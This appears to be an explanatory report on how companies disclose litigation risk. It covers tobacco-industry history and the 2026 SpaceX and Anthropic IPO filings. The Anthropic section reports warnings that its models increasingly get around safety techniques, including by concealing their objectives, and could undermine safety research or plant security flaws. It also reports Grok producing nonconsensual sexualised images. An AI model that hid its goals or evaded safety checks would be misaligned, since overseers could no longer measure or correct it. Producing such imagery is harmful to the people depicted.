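A hypothetical AI developer has a pre-tax profit of $3 billion and net assets of $50 billion. It expects to settle suits by a group of families for between $200 million and $600 million, with no amount in that range more likely than another. A loss of up to $2 billion in a state consumer-protection suit is reasonably possible. The chance that mass litigation over its chatbot will cost it $80 billion, more than its net assets, is remote.

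| Possible loss | Effect on profit | In the notes | In the risk factors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Family suits: probable, $200–600 million | $200 million charge | Up to $400 million more | Yes |
| State suit: reasonably possible, up to $2 billion | None | Up to $2 billion | Yes |
| Mass litigation: remote, $80 billion | None | None | Yes, usually without a figure |

The company reports a profit of $2.8 billion and discloses a possible further loss of $2.4 billion. If it concludes it can't estimate the further loss, it leaves out the $2.4 billion figure. It also may not have to disclose the $200 million separately, unless leaving it out would mislead readers.

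The $80 billion loss appears only among the risk factors, not in the accounts, because a company can't accrue a remote loss however large it is. At a 1% chance, the expected cost would be $800 million, four times the accrual. The usual defence of this rule is that accounts should measure losses the company has probably already suffered. Governance Intelligence's *New look costs* explains that the requirement for a reasonable estimate is also meant to keep very uncertain figures from undermining the accounts.

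An investor who watches only profit could get very little warning of a large settlement. If damaging documents came out and a loss from mass litigation became reasonably possible, the company would add a paragraph to the notes to its financial statements, perhaps without an estimate of the loss. If it then agreed to pay $30 billion, the whole amount could reduce profit in a single quarter.

### How Philip Morris applied the rule

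Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, whose parent company is now called Altria, had 125 smoking-and-health cases pending in the United States at the end of 1995. In its *Consolidated Financial Statements for the period ended December 31, 1995* (1996), management wrote that it could not make a "meaningful estimate" of the possible loss. It accepted that losing some cases could materially affect the company's financial position, but believed the overall outcome should not.

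Five of the 125 cases came from states trying to recover the cost of treating smokers. Massachusetts, one of the five, had demanded about $1.37 billion from Philip Morris and other defendants. It had about 2.3% of the US population, so similar demands from every state would have totaled roughly $60 billion. Philip Morris sold 46% of American cigarettes, so its share would have been about $27 billion, nearly twice its shareholders' equity of $14 billion.

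That calculation is crude, and there were good reasons to discount it in January 1996. Only five states had sued, and a West Virginia court had thrown out eight of that state's ten claims. But anyone who read the notes closely could find the figures, and they were a much better guide to the danger than management's reassurance.

The number of cases then rose quickly:

| End of year | Pending US cases, approximately | Charge for tobacco settlements that year |
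| --- | --- | --- |
| 1995 | 125 | None shown |
| 1996 | 230 | None shown |
| 1997 | 530 | $1.5 billion |
| 1998 | 665 | $3.4 billion |

Each of the last three counts is the sum of the injury cases, class actions and cost-recovery suits in Philip Morris' *Exhibit 13* (1999), the part of its 1998 annual report that contains the accounts. The 1998 count excludes the state suits that Philip Morris had just settled.

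GAO's *Tobacco* (1998), a report by Congress's audit office, used filings like these to track the litigation because no central database existed. It found that suits to recover health costs were growing fastest and much more expensive than the others. Settlements with four states accounted for about 98% of the $41.8 billion that the industry had by then agreed or been ordered to pay over 25 years. The four largest companies refused to tell the GAO what they were spending on their defence.

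Philip Morris recorded its losses only when it settled. Its 1997 charge covered settlements with Mississippi, Florida and Texas, and with flight attendants who had brought a class action. Texas didn't settle until January 16, 1998, but the company still included the cost in its 1997 accounts, presumably because it hadn't yet published them and the claim was about earlier conduct. Philip Morris reported $1.1 billion in settlement charges for the first nine months of 1998 and $3.4 billion for the full year, so about two-thirds of the total came in the quarter when it signed the Master Settlement Agreement.

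The $3.4 billion is small compared with the industry settlement, which was worth roughly $200 billion over 25 years. Philip Morris accrued only the "fixed and determinable" portions of what it owed. The remaining payments depended on future cigarette sales, so the company treated them as an ongoing cost. Deloitte explains this treatment using a similar hypothetical settlement, in which a tobacco company that stopped selling cigarettes would owe nothing more, so each year's sales create that year's debt. The treatment follows the standard's logic, although nobody seriously expected Philip Morris to stop selling cigarettes. In the first quarter of 1999, Philip Morris reported nothing on its separate line for settlement charges.

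Philip Morris's management called the company's share of the future payments "not currently estimable", but it published enough information for a rough estimate. The industry would eventually owe $9.4 billion a year before adjustments, and Philip Morris had about half the market, so its share would be around $4.7 billion a year. That is close to the $5.2 billion that its US cigarette business earned in 1998 before settlement and redundancy charges. The estimate does not account for price rises or falling sales, but investors would still have found it useful.

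By early 1998, investors in Philip Morris had evidently allowed for large losses that weren't in its accounts. The company's *Form 10-K* (1998) put the market value of the shares held by outside investors at about $103 billion that February. This was roughly 16 times the previous year's profit, while large American companies typically traded at well over 20 times theirs. The company history *Philip Morris Companies Inc* quotes an analyst, Martin Feldman, who argued that month that the price reflected "exaggerated levels of uncertainty". The low price probably had other causes too.

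### The latest accounts

The wording has changed little. In Altria's *2025 Annual Report*, management concludes that, with some exceptions, a loss is not probable in any pending case and that it can't estimate the possible loss. The company faced 182 individual smoking cases at the end of 2025, not counting those that followed the break-up of a large Florida class action. Its accrued liability for smoking and certain other litigation was only $71 million.

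Juries had awarded roughly $110 million against Altria's cigarette subsidiary in six cases that weren't yet final. Altria had not recorded these awards as losses because it considered an eventual loss not probable and the amount impossible to estimate. That position is surprising when a jury has already set an amount, although courts do overturn or reduce such awards.

The company's record partly supports its position. Outside that Florida litigation, 87 tobacco cases involving the subsidiary had reached a verdict since 1999, and defendants won 53 of them. A loss in any single case may therefore not be probable. But the subsidiary has paid about $1.1 billion in judgments and settlements since October 2004, plus interest, so it will almost certainly lose or settle some of its current cases. An AI developer facing hundreds of separate injury claims could make the same case-by-case argument,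 and its investors would do well to consider the claims as a group.

The settlements with the states cost Altria another $3.0 billion in 2025, 27 years after the main agreement. Altria included this charge in its cost of sales, and it equaled about 15% of the company's revenue from cigarettes and cigars.

### Kenvue and the division of talc claims

Kenvue, which makes Tylenol and Johnson's Baby Powder, shows that a company can go public during mass litigation. Its parent, Johnson & Johnson, sold about a tenth of it for $3.8 billion in May 2023. Tens of thousands of people were then suing Johnson & Johnson in the United States, alleging that its talc products had given them cancer.

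Kenvue disclosed in its S-1 that Johnson & Johnson would keep the liabilities for talc products sold in the United States and Canada, and would reimburse Kenvue if it had to pay any of them. Kenvue kept the liabilities for the rest of the world. This arrangement made the shares easier to sell, but a contract between two companies doesn't stop an injured person from suing either of them. Kenvue also disclosed the risk that Johnson & Johnson might be unable or unwilling to pay. In October 2025 about 3,000 people sued Johnson & Johnson and Kenvue's British subsidiary in London over talc. Johnson & Johnson responded that Kenvue was responsible for talc claims outside the United States and Canada.

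The parent company, Johnson & Johnson, recorded the largest accounting charges itself. It recorded $6.9 billion in the first quarter of 2023 after proposing to settle the American claims through a subsidiary's bankruptcy. In 2025, after a judge rejected its third attempt to use bankruptcy, it decided to fight the claims in court and reversed about $7 billion of its accruals. This raised its profit, although the claims were still pending, because the company no longer planned to settle in that way.

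An AI developer could try to divide its liabilities like this by selling shares in a new company while an older one kept the claims over past products. SpaceX did the opposite by merging with xAI before its IPO.

### Attempts to make companies disclose more

Critics have long complained that the standard lets companies reveal too little. The textbook chapter *Accounting for Contingencies* blames the standard's vague definitions and notes that many companies class all their possible losses as only reasonably possible and so report no amounts. An article in the Financial Analysts Journal, *FASB Statement No. 5*, objected that a company generally doesn't have to disclose that it is uninsured or underinsured. Inadequate insurance could matter as much as the lawsuits themselves for a young company whose product might injure people.

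In June 2008, the FASB proposed changes to Statement No. 5. Posner (2008), in *FASB proposes new Statement No. 5*, attributes the proposal to investors' concern that companies weren't giving them enough information early enough. The proposal would have greatly expanded the range of possible losses that companies had to disclose (CCBJ, *Probable Remote Highlights Proposed FASB Disclosure About Litigation*). Lawyers were alarmed, and Goodwin's *Proposed FAS 5 Amendment Poses Heightened Risks* (2008) warned that the new requirements would cover threatened lawsuits as well as pending ones.

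A milder draft followed in July 2010. According to Kelley Drye's *Financial Accounting Standards Board Opts to Postpone Changes to Contingencies Disclosure*, companies would have had to disclose figures that were publicly available and not legally confidential. They might also have had to disclose some remote claims, if someone had already made them. The $80 billion claim in the worked example could have appeared in the notes once plaintiffs filed it. The FASB postponed the draft and dropped the project in July 2012.

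Companies had argued that the disclosures would help the people suing them. If a developer faces one big case and reveals that it has accrued $500 million, the plaintiff's lawyers will treat $500 million as the least they should accept. Shareholders would pay for any resulting increase in the settlement, so they have some reason to prefer that the company not disclose the amount.

The argument is much weaker when a company has many cases. Altria publishes its total litigation accruals, including what it added and paid each year. A plaintiff can't work out from the total what the company expects to pay in any one case. A developer with hundreds of injury suits could do the same. It could also publish the number of claims and the amount it has paid to settle them without revealing its lawyers' opinion of any pending case.

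The SEC can still press companies for more disclosure under the existing rules. Its staff regularly challenge disclosures about possible losses, according to Deloitte. In guidance quoted in Deloitte's *Disclosure Considerations*, the staff also ask companies to explain what makes their estimates unreliable and how far their accruals cover claims not yet made.

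## What SpaceX, Anthropic and other AI developers told investors

SpaceX and Anthropic followed the same disclosure rules but warned investors about very different things. SpaceX mainly described problems that had already reached regulators and courts, many of them over sexualised images that people made with Grok. Anthropic's warnings were much longer, and the most striking were about disasters that haven't happened. SpaceX also gave a figure of about $530 million for its probable legal losses, though this is harder to interpret than it looks.

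### SpaceX's account of Grok

SpaceX sent the SEC a confidential draft of its S-1 on April 1, 2026, and published the filing in May. *The SpaceX IPO filing has arrived* (2026) counts 36 pages of risk factors, which cover rockets and satellites as well as AI. In SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated June 3, the first long warning about AI starts on page 31, after warnings about the Starship rocket, launch licences and radio spectrum.

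Grok has a "Spicy" mode for images and an "Unhinged" mode for voice. SpaceX told investors that it designed such modes to produce "more candid, direct, or less reserved or irreverent" output, and that they carry "heightened risks". The risks it listed include explicit content, misinformation and "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery". It added that offering the modes may lead to more lawsuits and investigations.

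This is unusual because SpaceX was describing a feature's intended behavior, not a malfunction. SpaceX contrasted the two modes with its own "standard offerings", so a plaintiff claiming a design defect could argue that SpaceX already sells a safer alternative. The plaintiff would still have to show that the standard version would have prevented the harm.

SpaceX then said that regulators and police in several countries were investigating allegations that people had used its AI products to make explicit images of others without their consent, or to show children in sexualised contexts. The company was also defending "putative" class actions over these allegations, meaning suits whose lawyers want to represent a group but don't yet have a judge's permission. It acknowledged that it had previously lost access to certain markets. It didn't name them in that passage, but Indonesia and Malaysia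 had blocked Grok in January.

SpaceX wrote that these things had already happened. Investors in Alphabet and Facebook had complained that those companies presented known events as mere possibilities, and SpaceX avoided that mistake. But in this passage it didn't say how many suits there are, which courts are hearing them or how much the plaintiffs want.

SpaceX described two inquiries in more detail. In February 2026 the Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises SpaceX's AI business under EU privacy law, began examining how Grok handles Europeans' personal data, including children's, on Musk's social network X. In the United States the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, has asked several large technology companies how they check the safety of chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers. The FTC inquiry is more closely related to claims that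 a chatbot drove someone to suicide.

SpaceX warned that regulators may increasingly base fines on global revenue. For the most serious breaches of EU privacy law, the maximum fine for a large company is 4% of its worldwide annual revenue. xAI's own revenue was much smaller than SpaceX's, but a regulator could now argue that the calculation should include revenue from rockets and satellite internet.

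In August 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court froze the Brazilian assets of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, over alleged violations of Brazilian law by X, another of Elon Musk's companies, which SpaceX didn't own at the time. SpaceX told investors that something similar could happen again, in Brazil or elsewhere. American courts rarely make a parent company pay a subsidiary's debts, so SpaceX may have more protection in the United States if it keeps xAI's liabilities in a separate subsidiary.

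SpaceX also relies on laws that protect online services. The best known is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields websites from most liability for what their users post. SpaceX described the protected activities as "including linking, caching, ranking, recommending and hosting". Those activities fit a social network better than a chatbot, which writes its own answers. SpaceX could still argue that the law covers Grok, because the word "including" means the list is not complete. The company warned that new legislation or court rulings could weaken these protections.

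SpaceX's warnings about injury claims are vague. It listed product liability as one of more than 30 subjects covered by laws that apply to its AI products and X. In a separate risk factor, it conceded that Grok's output could be inaccurate, harmful or illegal. It noted that people have misused AI in ways that threaten others' "safety, financial security, or mental well-being". It also said it had already faced investigations and lawsuits over its AI's output, but described none of them in that passage.

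Parts of this warning are standard text. Microsoft warned in its 2018 annual report that controversial data practices could impair the acceptance of AI, and SpaceX used nearly the same sentence. Such wording predates Grok by about five years, so it doesn't help an investor judge Grok in particular.

SpaceX disclosed just as briefly that it was being sued over the use of copyrighted works to train its models, and that others might sue. Some of its contracts could also require it to defend customers and partners against infringement claims and pay what they owe.

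SpaceX gave more detail about a dispute over the gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that its data centres rely on for power. Various parties had sued or threatened to sue, alleging that SpaceX ran the turbines without the required permits. SpaceX wrote that it had since obtained the permits, but that a court could still stop it from using the turbines. Investors can look up this dispute much more easily than the unnamed class actions over images.

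SpaceX also described its safeguards, including automated filters, human reviewers and age controls. These descriptions are about the present, so warnings about the future wouldn't protect SpaceX if those descriptions turned out to be false. Elsewhere it admitted that it was still integrating xAI, and that many steps, including introducing suitable "controls and procedures", were "not yet complete".

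### What the $530 million may cover

Reports differ on what the $530 million is for. *The SpaceX IPO filing has arrived* attributes it to legal fights that SpaceX inherited from Musk's AI and social media companies. *SpaceX Tells Investors Grok’s Loose Guardrails Create Legal Risk*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, links it only "in part" to complaints about Grok's sexualised images. Neither breaks the figure down. The filing's section on legal proceedings is two sentences long and refers readers to the notes to SpaceX's accounts.

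X could account for much of the reserve. After Musk bought the company, then called Twitter, in 2022 and dismissed thousands of employees, some of them brought a class action for about $500 million in unpaid severance. The two sides reached a tentative settlement in August 2025 but did not announce the amount. SpaceX lists employment, advertising, privacy and defamation among the subjects of past claims against X and its AI products. If disputes like these make up most of the reserve, it is nearly useless for predicting what injuries from chatbots will cost.

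An accrual may cover only the low end of the expected losses, so the class actions over Grok's images could cost SpaceX far more than the $530 million it accrued, even if it applied the accounting rules correctly.

SpaceX can afford the $530 million it has reserved. It lost about $4.3 billion in the first three months of 2026, so the reserve equals about 11 days of losses at that rate. The reserve is also less than 1% of the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June.

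An accrual reveals little about long-term danger to shareholders. The cigarette maker Altria has accrued $71 million, less than a seventh of SpaceX's reserve. Altria expects to win or appeal its cases one by one, whereas SpaceX's management evidently thinks it will soon lose or settle some of its disputes.

### Anthropic's warnings

Anthropic devoted about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in its S-1 to risk factors, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The company warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people "within our organization" share this concern.

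Anthropic could hardly have left out the risk of human extinction, because investors who had read its staff's statements would have found a prospectus without that warning hard to take seriously. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. When a researcher resigned from the company in September with a public warning, a colleague put the odds of extinction above 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). Semafor was curious enough about how Anthropic's lawyers would word the risk factor to draft its own version.

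Anthropic's warnings about its own use of Claude are more informative for estimating the risk of lawsuits. Nolan quotes the company as saying that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly do its research, including its safety research. The company warned that misaligned models, which pursue goals their developer didn't intend, could undermine that research or introduce security flaws into its systems or the training of later models. It added that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

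A failure of this kind could lead to ordinary lawsuits. If a flaw entered Claude this way and caused thousands of businesses to lose data, they would sue for the cost. Anthropic's contracts might limit what its customers could recover, but they wouldn't bind a third party whose records a customer had lost.

Anthropic also regards this automation as essential. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Investors therefore know that Anthropic is unlikely to avoid the risk by keeping Claude out of its research.

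Anthropic told investors that "bad actors have already conducted high-profile cyberattacks" using AI, and that misuse in biology could do even greater harm. Anthropic didn't specify in that sentence whose AI the attackers used, though in November 2025 it had reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its own programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations.

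Anthropic also warned that AI could concentrate wealth and power, and that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

Anthropic's dispute with the US government is much more concrete. In February President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, after it refused to allow every lawful use of its models, which could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, then designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". In August a federal district court largely sided with the company and ruled that the government had retaliated against it in violation of the First Amendment. A divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Nolan reports that Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

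Anthropic is the plaintiff in this case, so its main risk is lost business, not damages. It warned investors of "significant reputational harm" however the case ends. It also expects that some customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Such terms could matter in a later injury case, because a customer with enough bargaining power might make Anthropic agree to cover the customer's legal costs if Claude harms someone.

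*Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) quotes the company's statement that courts have not "authoritatively resolved" how copyright law applies to training AI models. Anthropic wrote that it believes in good faith that its acquisition and use of training data are protected by fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without permission. Under the *Omnicare* ruling, such an opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out facts that undercut it. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books.

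Anthropic amended the filing several times before the sale. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that one amendment added new text on AI safety along with the third-quarter results. Revenue for the quarter was $17.0 billion, but the company had an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. An accrual as large as SpaceX's would have nearly doubled that loss.

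Anthropic's cash also affects which lawsuits it has to describe. Mowshowitz calculates from the S-1 that the company had $131 billion on hand before the IPO, and its November share sales added roughly $117.6 billion, for a total of about $249 billion. If all of that counts as current assets, Anthropic could leave a damages claim of nearly $25 billion out of its list of pending cases under Item 103, unless another rule required it to mention the claim. But Anthropic can't spend all this money on lawsuits, because it has also committed to $895.4 billion of computing costs, according to Rijo.

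### The two filings compared

The table compares the passages described above. It doesn't cover the notes to the accounts, where companies usually put amounts and case names.

| Warning | Has it happened? | Product named | Amount | Case or inquiry named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpaceX: harmful content | Yes, according to pending suits and investigations | Grok and two of its modes | None | Irish and FTC inquiries, but no lawsuit |
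| SpaceX: copyright | Yes, according to a pending suit | No, only "AI models" | None | None |
| SpaceX: gas turbines | Yes, according to pending suits | Data centres in Southaven | None | Place but no case |
| Anthropic: catastrophe | No | No | None | None |
| Anthropic: misaligned models in its own work | Partly, since models already evade some safety techniques | Claude | None | None |
| Anthropic: cyberattacks | Yes, using AI in general | No | None | None |
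| Anthropic: government dispute | Yes | Anthropic's models | None | Supply-chain designation |
| Anthropic: copyright | Law unsettled | No, only model training | None | None |

None of these warnings gives a dollar amount for a particular harm. SpaceX's $530 million is a total for several disputes, so an investor can't use it to estimate the cost of one kind of claim.

SpaceX's filing is still the better starting point for estimating injury claims. It links a named product to a particular kind of harm and confirms that people have already sued over it, so an investor can search court records for the details. Anthropic was more open about how little it can control or measure, but nobody can estimate expected damages from a term as broad as "existential risks".

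The companies' products explain some of this difference. SpaceX offers an image generator to the users of a social network, and its images quickly harmed identifiable people. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and programmers, and an error by Claude in a company's software may harm people who never learn that Claude was involved.

### Whether Anthropic said enough

Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treated most alignment problems as routine. He thinks the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible, and that it downplayed the danger "quite a lot".

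He has a point about the grammar. In Nolan's paraphrase, Anthropic warns about AI systems that are "misused, weaponized, or allowed to operate with high autonomy". This wording leaves out who allows it, which matters because Anthropic sells AI agents that work with little supervision. But the criticism doesn't apply to the warnings about the company's own research, where Anthropic wrote plainly about "our models" and what they might do to its systems. Those passages are also more useful to a shareholder than another paragraph on extinction would have been.

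The headline of a commentary in Fortune criticizes Anthropic for a different reason, that it spent 69,800 words on risks to investors and said little about the risks to everyone else. Item 105 largely requires that focus, so harm to outsiders belongs in the risk factors only if it could also harm the company. Anthropic might not need to mention a possible disaster if the victims could never sue and no customers left.

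Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Yet Anthropic states on the cover of its S-1 that it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Its directors could therefore more easily justify withdrawing a profitable product or paying victims more than a court would order.

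Ordinary shareholders who disagreed could do little about it. The founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust generally elects the majority of the board. According to Law360, the company warned investors that replacing its directors and managers may be difficult. SpaceX's shareholders have similarly little power over Musk, who could refuse to settle any lawsuit over Grok even if most shareholders wanted to.

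The warnings don't seem to have put buyers off. Anthropic's *S-1/A-3*, filed the day before the company set its price, covers an offering of 825 million shares, but the company sold 980 million in the first sale. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares rose on their first day even though American stock indexes were at seven-month lows. Buyers may have considered the risks and accepted them, or they may have known about them for years and not read the 94 pages.

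### Other developers

Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, went public before either American company. Both listed in Hong Kong, under its disclosure rules, in January 2026. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery had already sued MiniMax in California in September 2025, alleging that its video generator copied their characters. Buyers of MiniMax's shares could look up that case, which is easier to assess than a general warning about copyright.

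OpenAI will probably have to describe both kinds of risk. Its executives, like Anthropic's, have publicly discussed catastrophic dangers, and like SpaceX it has a very large consumer audience and faces lawsuits. Semafor reports that the law firms Cooley and Wachtell are working on its offering. They now have two published examples to work from, and OpenAI will find it hard to justify saying less than either company did about a risk it shares.

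## How cigarette makers won in court for forty years and then lost

Investors can't tell from the SpaceX and Anthropic filings what an injury claim against either company would cost. For about forty years, cigarette makers paid only legal fees when they faced injury claims. They later settled with the states, probably because richer and more sympathetic plaintiffs sued and could read the companies' own files. Medical evidence doesn't explain the settlements, because the US Surgeon General's advisers had already concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer.

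### Why smokers lost

Ira Lowe, a factory worker with lung cancer, sued R.J. Reynolds in St. Louis in March 1954 and later dropped the case. Engstrom and Rabin (2021), in *Pursuing Public Health Through Litigation*, cite estimates of 275 to 813 such suits over the next four decades. About two dozen reached trial, and no smoker collected damages.

To prove causation, a smoker needed testimony from doctors, cancer specialists and epidemiologists, who study disease in whole populations. A smoker who proved causation could still lose. In *Pritchard v. Liggett & Myers Tobacco Company*, the jury found that Chesterfield cigarettes were a cause of Otto Pritchard's cancer, but that the company hadn't been negligent. Pritchard, who had sued in 1954, went through two trials and two appeals, then gave up before the third trial.

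The companies' other main defence was that smokers had chosen to smoke. Under the traditional doctrine of assumption of risk, someone who knows of a danger and voluntarily accepts it can't recover any damages for the resulting harm. Many states have since adopted comparative fault, under which the jury divides the blame by percentage and the plaintiff's award shrinks by their share. In some of those states, a plaintiff who bears more than half the blame still gets nothing.

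The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *The Second Wave of Tobacco Litigation* reports that in the 1980s the companies were still arguing both that nobody had proved smoking causes any disease and that smokers knew the claimed risks. These arguments were in tension, since smokers could hardly have known of a danger that the companies said was unproven. But a defendant may offer a jury alternative arguments, and a company could win if jurors accepted either one.

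The choice defence had some scholarly support. The economist W. Kip Viscusi analysed a 1985 survey that the industry's lawyers had commissioned. Respondents guessed on average that about 43 of every 100 smokers would get lung cancer, while Viscusi put the true figure at 5 to 10. If smokers overestimated the danger and smoked anyway, a better warning might not have stopped them. The psychologist Paul Slovic replied that many smokers think the danger applies to other smokers, or expect to quit before it reaches them, so they could give a high estimate in a survey without having accepted that risk personally.

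This defence also allowed the companies' lawyers to investigate a plaintiff's whole life. They questioned childhood friends, neighbours and former spouses under oath, and asked about eating habits, marriages and church attendance. One woman dropped her suits after days of questions about subjects that included her infertility and her adopted son's suicide.

The companies also refused to settle. Engstrom and Rabin quote a 1977 industry memo telling lawyers to "refuse to settle any case for any amount". The reason, according to a 1980 R.J. Reynolds memo, was fear that one loss or settlement would bring thousands of new claimants. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a $200,000 settlement would lead 5,000 other smokers to demand the same. Settling would then cost about $1 billion, so the company could sensibly spend $10 million fighting that one case. The smoker's lawyer could not sensibly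 spend that much, because the fee would be perhaps a third of a single award.

*A Sociolegal History of the Tobacco Tort Litigation* (Rabin, 1992) describes two waves of suits, in the 1950s and the 1980s, that both failed against this strategy. Court orders worsened the imbalance by forbidding plaintiffs' lawyers to share the documents they obtained, so each new lawyer, often working alone, had to start again. An R.J. Reynolds lawyer later boasted in a memo, paraphrasing General Patton, that the company had won "by making that other son of a bitch spend all his [money]".

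### Cipollone v. Liggett

Rose Cipollone of New Jersey began smoking Chesterfields in 1942, hoping to look like the "pretty girls and movie stars" in the advertisements, according to the Third Circuit's opinion in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1990). In 1955 she switched to L&M, also made by Liggett, which advertised the filter as "just what the doctor ordered". She smoked one or two packs a day for about forty years, later choosing brands from Philip Morris and Lorillard, and still smoked occasionally in secret after surgeons removed a lung in 1982. She and her husband Antonio sued all three companies in August 1983, and she died the following year.

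Her testimony helped both sides. For years her husband had shown her press reports about the danger of smoking, and she had prayed not to get cancer. But she said she hadn't believed the reports, and that tobacco companies "wouldn't do anything that was really going to kill you".

Since January 1966, federal law had required a health warning on every cigarette pack. In 1986 the companies won a ruling from the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, that this law preempted, or displaced, state-law claims about later advertising and warnings. The four-month trial in 1988 was therefore mostly about what Liggett had done before 1966.

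The jury found that Liggett should have warned people before 1966, and that its failure to do so contributed to Rose Cipollone's smoking and death. But it put 80% of the blame on her, which under New Jersey law barred any damages on that claim. It also rejected the fraud and conspiracy claims. It awarded $400,000, all of it to her husband, because Liggett had broken an express warranty, a factual promise that becomes part of a sale, by advertising its cigarettes as safe. No jury had previously held a cigarette company liable in a smoker's death, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Firm Held Liable in Smoking Death*.

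The Third Circuit set the verdict aside in 1990 and ordered a new trial for two reasons. The trial judge, H. Lee Sarokin, hadn't let Liggett try to prove that Rose Cipollone disbelieved the advertisements, and a buyer who disbelieves a promise can't sue over it. Sarokin had also let jurors hold her smoking after 1965 against her while forbidding them to consider Liggett's conduct in the same years, which the appeals court thought unfair to her.

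The Supreme Court then took up preemption. Congress had passed two labelling laws. The 1965 law said that nobody could require a "statement" about smoking and health in cigarette advertising, beyond the official label on the pack. The 1969 law was broader and stopped states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition" on advertising or promotion for reasons of smoking and health. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc* (1992), seven of the nine justices agreed that the 1965 law left injury suits alone, but they split three ways on the 1969 law. Justice John Paul Stevens and three others reasoned that an award of damages can work as a requirement, since companies change their behaviour to avoid paying, and so they went through the claims one at a time. Three justices would have let all the claims proceed and two would have blocked them all, so the Stevens group decided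 the result:

| Claim about conduct after 1969 | Could it proceed? |
| --- | --- |
| Advertisements should have carried more or clearer warnings | No |
| Advertisements played down the official warning | No |
| The company tested or researched its cigarettes carelessly | Yes |
| The company broke a promise in its advertisements | Yes |
| The company lied about facts in its advertisements | Yes |
| The company hid facts | Yes, if it had a duty to disclose them by some route other than advertising |
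| Several companies conspired to deceive the public | Yes |

A smoker could still win by proving deliberate deception, but that required evidence of what the company knew. Sarokin had thought the documents in the case were evidence of a "sophisticated conspiracy" to counter the medical research. The jury, which could consider only events before 1966, had disagreed.

The Cipollones' son, who had taken over the case after both parents died, dropped it in November 1992, a few months before the new trial. Judge Sarokin had withdrawn from the case that September, after the Third Circuit removed him from a related one. In his 1992 opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc*, he denied any bias.

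Money was probably the main reason for giving up. The lawyers had advanced more than $650,000 in expenses and put in about $2.9 million of working time, according to the New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division's *Smith v. RJ Reynolds Tobacco Co* (1993). The $400,000 award wouldn't have covered their expenses even if it had been upheld. The companies had also asked the trial court to make the family pay part of a $235,000 bill for transcripts, witnesses' travel and similar costs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

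*Cipollone* was one of eight cases that three New Jersey law firms had agreed to bring together in 1983. The companies' lawyers spent 222 days questioning fact witnesses in those cases, and the plaintiffs' lawyers spent 80. In December 1992, two of the firms tried to withdraw from the *Smith* case and offered to give up any claim to their past fees and expenses, but nobody could find a lawyer willing to replace them. One of the two, Budd Larner, also tried to withdraw from *Haines v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1993), but a federal district judge in New Jersey refused, reasoning that lawyers who work for a share of the winnings accept the risk of losing money.

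### The companies' own papers

Within two years smokers had much better evidence. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a Kentucky law firm that worked for the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, had secretly copied thousands of pages of the company's documents. In 1994 the copies reached Congress, the press and Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. In one of them, a 1963 memo, the company's top lawyer wrote that nicotine is addictive and that the company was therefore in the business of selling an addictive drug. The heads of the seven largest cigarette companies had told Congress under oath in April 1994 that they didn't believe nicotine was addictive.

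In 1995, Jeffrey Wigand, Brown & Williamson's former head of research, testified in Mississippi's case against the industry. He could explain the chemistry in the documents to a court, including how the company used ammonia to strengthen nicotine's effect.

These disclosures weakened the choice defence in two ways. Smokers can accept only the risks they know about, and the companies had spent decades denying the risks of smoking. In January 1954 they paid for a full-page statement in 448 newspapers declaring that their products were "not injurious to health". And if nicotine is addictive, a person who started smoking at 16 didn't freely choose every cigarette afterwards. The documents were also the kind of evidence smokers needed for the fraud and conspiracy claims that had survived *Cipollone*.

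In August 1996 a Florida jury awarded $750,000 to Grady Carter, a former air-traffic controller who had lost half a lung to cancer. Juries had turned against the industry less than some commentators inferred from the verdict. By January 2007 cigarette makers had paid judgments in only six individual smokers' cases, according to a brief that Engstrom and Rabin cite. Smokers' lawyers now had more money and far better documents, but each smoker still had to prove their own illness and answer for their own decision to smoke.

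### The states as plaintiffs

In May 1994 Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, avoided both problems by suing the companies for what the state had spent on treating poor smokers. Much of this money went through Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes that states run and partly fund. The companies couldn't blame the state for smoking or investigate its private life. The state argued that the companies had wronged it directly by deceiving the public, and had left it with bills they should have paid. Moore filed in a chancery court, where a judge normally decides without a jury.

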